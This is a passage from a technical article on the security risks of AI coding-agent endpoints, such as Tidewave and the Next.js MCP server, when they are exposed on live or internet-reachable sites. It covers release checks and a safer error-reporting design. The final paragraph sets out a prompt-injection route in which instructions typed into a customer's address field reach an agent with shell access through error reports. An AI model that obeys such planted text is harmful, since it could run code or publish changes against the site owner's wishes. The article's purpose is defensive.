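| The live site runs in development mode | Leaving out the package or route, and the startup check | The `next` shortcut is documented. For Tidewave, this follows from the conditions it tests |
| A container publishes the site's port | The local listening address, and Tidewave's address check if the programmer turns it off | Tidewave documents the need to turn it off. The exposure is reasoning |
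| A tunnel forwards outside traffic to a laptop | The local listening address and the address check | Tidewave documents this for a private network. The public case is reasoning |
| A reverse proxy runs on the same machine | The local listening address and the address check | Tidewave documents this |

Running a live server in development mode is the worst of these cases for Tidewave, because its tools may then be connected to the real database. This can easily happen by accident, since Mix, Elixir's build tool, uses the development environment unless the operator chooses another. Listening only on a local address and checking the caller's address would still keep strangers out if they connected directly, but a live site usually has a proxy in front of it, which can make outside requests appear local.

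When Tidewave runs inside a container, it refuses requests from the programmer's own browser because they seem to come from another machine. The older Phoenix instructions offer two fixes: turning on `allow_remote_access`, or redirecting the port so that the request appears local. Turning on `allow_remote_access` removes the address check. Docker normally publishes a port on every network interface of the host, so other people on the network could then call `project_eval`. Publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:4000:4000` makes it reachable only from the host. As Tidewave points out, the container also confines whatever the agent does. However, the application's code and database password are usually inside the container too.

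When a reverse proxy such as nginx runs on the same machine as the application, every request reaches the application from 127.0.0.1. Tidewave's *Remote dev environment*, a setup guide that Dashbit tested in October 2026, relies on this to put the Caddy proxy in front of a Phoenix development server. It tells readers to leave `allow_remote_access` off because proxied requests pass the address check anyway.

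Phoenix sites have one more check, which accepts only requests for the hostname in the site's settings. During development that is `localhost`, so a request for `shop.example` would fail. The check is a weak barrier, because a programmer who wants the site's links to work will change the hostname, as the guide does. Even if the setting is left alone, nginx normally replaces the Host header with the name in its forwarding rule. For a program on the same machine, that name is often `localhost`, so the check would presumably pass.

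A tunnel works much like a proxy. A program on the programmer's laptop connects outward to a service with a web address and passes visitors' requests from that service to the local server. Programmers use tunnels to show unfinished work to a client or to receive test messages from a payment company. The Next.js documentation uses a tunnel's hostname as its example of one to add to the allowed list. Adding the hostname makes the site work through the tunnel but doesn't require visitors to enter a password. Censys found a server named `mac-bridge`, apparently on a personal laptop, that was reachable through the networking service Tailscale and offered a full command shell.

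Dashbit wrote its guide for teams that deliberately put a development site on the internet so that a designer or product manager can work on it from a browser. The guide calls for a separate server for each person, an account without administrator rights, no production data or credentials, and a password or private network in front of both the site and Tidewave's editor. These rules are strict because the editor gives its agents a shell. An earlier Tidewave guide warned that without a login, anyone could use the coding agent.

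### Removing code compared with switching it off

Next.js programmers can turn the endpoint off by setting `experimental.mcpServer` to false. The setting has no effect on the production build, which doesn't include the endpoint. On a development server reachable from the internet, it closes `/_next/mcp` but leaves the other development addresses open, including one that exposed source code in 2025. Replacing the development server with a production build closes them all.

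Removing code is generally safer than turning it off with a setting, because unused code can come back into use, as AI Engine's faulty OAuth check did in 2026. Settings also tend to vary between servers. An operator who copies a configuration file from a test machine may copy `allow_remote_access` with it.

A second reason to keep Tidewave out of production is that it changes the rest of the site as well as adding an endpoint, because its editor has to display the site inside a frame. The earlier Rails code removes the X-Frame-Options header from every ordinary page. Sites use this header to stop other websites from placing their pages in a frame and tricking visitors into clicking something they can't see. Tidewave also loosens the site's content security policy, which limits the scripts and frames a browser will accept. If the package got into production, customers' pages would lose these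 protections even if the address check refused every call to the endpoint.

An operator can change a setting in seconds during an emergency, whereas a new build may take half an hour. Removing the endpoint at build time also means that the programmer tests one version of the site and customers use another, so a fault that appears only in production is harder to reproduce. These drawbacks are acceptable when the tool can run any code.

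The way a programmer adds a tool can determine whether it goes into production. Sentry's *Spotlight* covers a debugging add-on for React Native, a framework for phone apps. The programmer can enable the add-on in two ways that look much the same in the code. Setting `spotlight: true` activates it only in development, while adding it to the list of integrations by hand activates it in every build.

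### Checks before and after a release

Before a release, the team can check the finished build for development tools. A Phoenix release's `lib` folder has a subfolder for each included package, so a script can stop the release if any subfolder's name begins with `tidewave`. For Rails, the script can check whether the `tidewave` gem is installed in the production container. Its presence doesn't prove that the site loads it, since a Rails app may have gems installed for every environment and load only some, but removing it has no downside.

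For Next.js, the most important check is that the site starts with `next start`, or whatever the hosting company uses to serve a production build. The development server writes its output to `.next/dev`, so finding that folder in a release suggests that somebody copied files from a laptop. The route table that `next build` prints may reveal a debugging page that a programmer wrote and forgot, but it won't help with `/_next/mcp`, which isn't one of the site's own pages. `next analyze` shows why a module is in the site's code, which helps when a debugging package was included as a dependency of another package.

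After the release, a script outside the company's network can send the live site a request for its tools. In outline:

```
for site in live_sites + staging_sites:
    normal = post(site + "/no-such-page-8315", list_tools)

    for path in ["/tidewave/mcp", "/_next/mcp"]:
        reply = post(site + path, list_tools)
        assert reply.status == normal.status
        assert "jsonrpc" not in reply.body
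```

The script compares each reply with the one for a made-up URL, because some sites answer every unknown URL with their front page and status 200. The release should fail even if the server refuses the request with status 403 and Tidewave's message about remote connections. That reply means the package is on the live server and only its IP address check is keeping strangers out.

The script should run outside the server and send no Origin header. Tidewave would treat a request from the server itself as local, and it would refuse a request from a web page because of the Origin header, even if an attacker's script could get in. The team should also try the application's own port, such as 3000 or 4000, in case it can be reached without going through the proxy. If the whole site is behind a password, the script has to log in first, since otherwise every address returns the same refusal.

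A test that checks the production site for the development endpoint will always pass if the test misspells the endpoint's path. Running the test once against a programmer's own server, where it should find the endpoint and fail, rules this out. The test is also worth repeating every day, because an engineer who restarts the site by hand during an outage may use the wrong command and expose the endpoint.

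### The 343 servers named "spotlight-mcp"

In its April 2026 scan, Censys found 343 services named "spotlight-mcp", or 2.7% of the total. Only LangGraph, a framework for building agents, was more common. Censys doesn't say who makes spotlight-mcp.

Sentry's Spotlight is the obvious candidate. It is a development tool that shows a programmer the errors and performance traces from an application on the same machine. Its central part, a small server called the sidecar, collects this data on port 8969. The package description has a section on Spotlight's MCP feature, and the tool is popular enough that several hundred copies on the internet would be plausible.

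That makes the match likely but not certain. Any programmer can give a server this name, and somebody could have written an MCP server for Apple's Mac search feature, which is also called Spotlight. Censys recorded each service's port and tool names, which would confirm the match if most of the 343 services use port 8969 and have the same tools as Sentry's package.

If the 343 services are Sentry's, the most likely cause is that people started the sidecar on rented servers, perhaps along with a development server. The add-on for phone apps wouldn't create such a service by itself, because it only sends data to a sidecar. But a programmer testing on a real phone needs a sidecar that other devices can reach, which may be why some accept connections from other machines. Callers could then presumably read error reports, which often include web addresses, fragments of code and details of the user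 who hit the error. How much of this is real customer data depends on whether the servers were running live sites, which the scan doesn't show. The services may also belong to fewer than 343 teams, since another common name in the same scan belonged almost entirely to one company.

### Agent access to production errors

Keeping development tools off live sites makes some faults harder to diagnose, because they appear only with real customers. Suppose the bookshop's checkout fails for anyone whose surname contains an apostrophe, but none of the invented customers in the development database has such a surname. An agent on the programmer's laptop could search for hours without finding the cause, while one that could read the live site's errors might find it in minutes.

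Giving an agent `project_eval` on a live server is riskier than letting engineers open a console there when something is badly wrong, as they already do. An engineer normally has to log in by name to get that console, while Tidewave's MCP endpoint relies on the caller being on the same machine. An agent also runs many more commands than a person would, with less chance for anyone to stop a bad one.

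A team can get most of the benefit without running code in the live application. The site can send its error reports to a separate service that the agent queries, such as Sentry, which has a hosted MCP server. An attacker who got into that server could read the reports but couldn't use it to run code in the bookshop's application. Its tools can also create the keys that applications use to send in errors, and can start an automatic fix, so a team that only wants diagnosis should leave those groups of tools off.

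A bookshop that built its own version might offer one tool that lists recent errors, one that returns the details of a single error, and one that lists slow pages. Each would run a fixed query through an account that can read only the error records. The endpoint would need a login for each programmer, a limit on how much a caller can fetch, and a log of the calls. The site should strip passwords, tokens and customers' details from each report before storing it, because a filter in the tool would leave the originals in the database. This might also remove the surname with the apostrophe, so the shop would have to keep some clue, such as which characters the field contained.

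Prompt injection remains a danger even with a well-built endpoint of this kind. A customer can type instructions for a language model into the delivery address field and then cause an error, and the agent will read those instructions in the error report. On the programmer's laptop, that agent may have access to a shell, the source code and permission to publish changes. A safer arrangement is for one agent to read the reports without shell or web access, and for a person to decide what to pass to the agent that changes the code.
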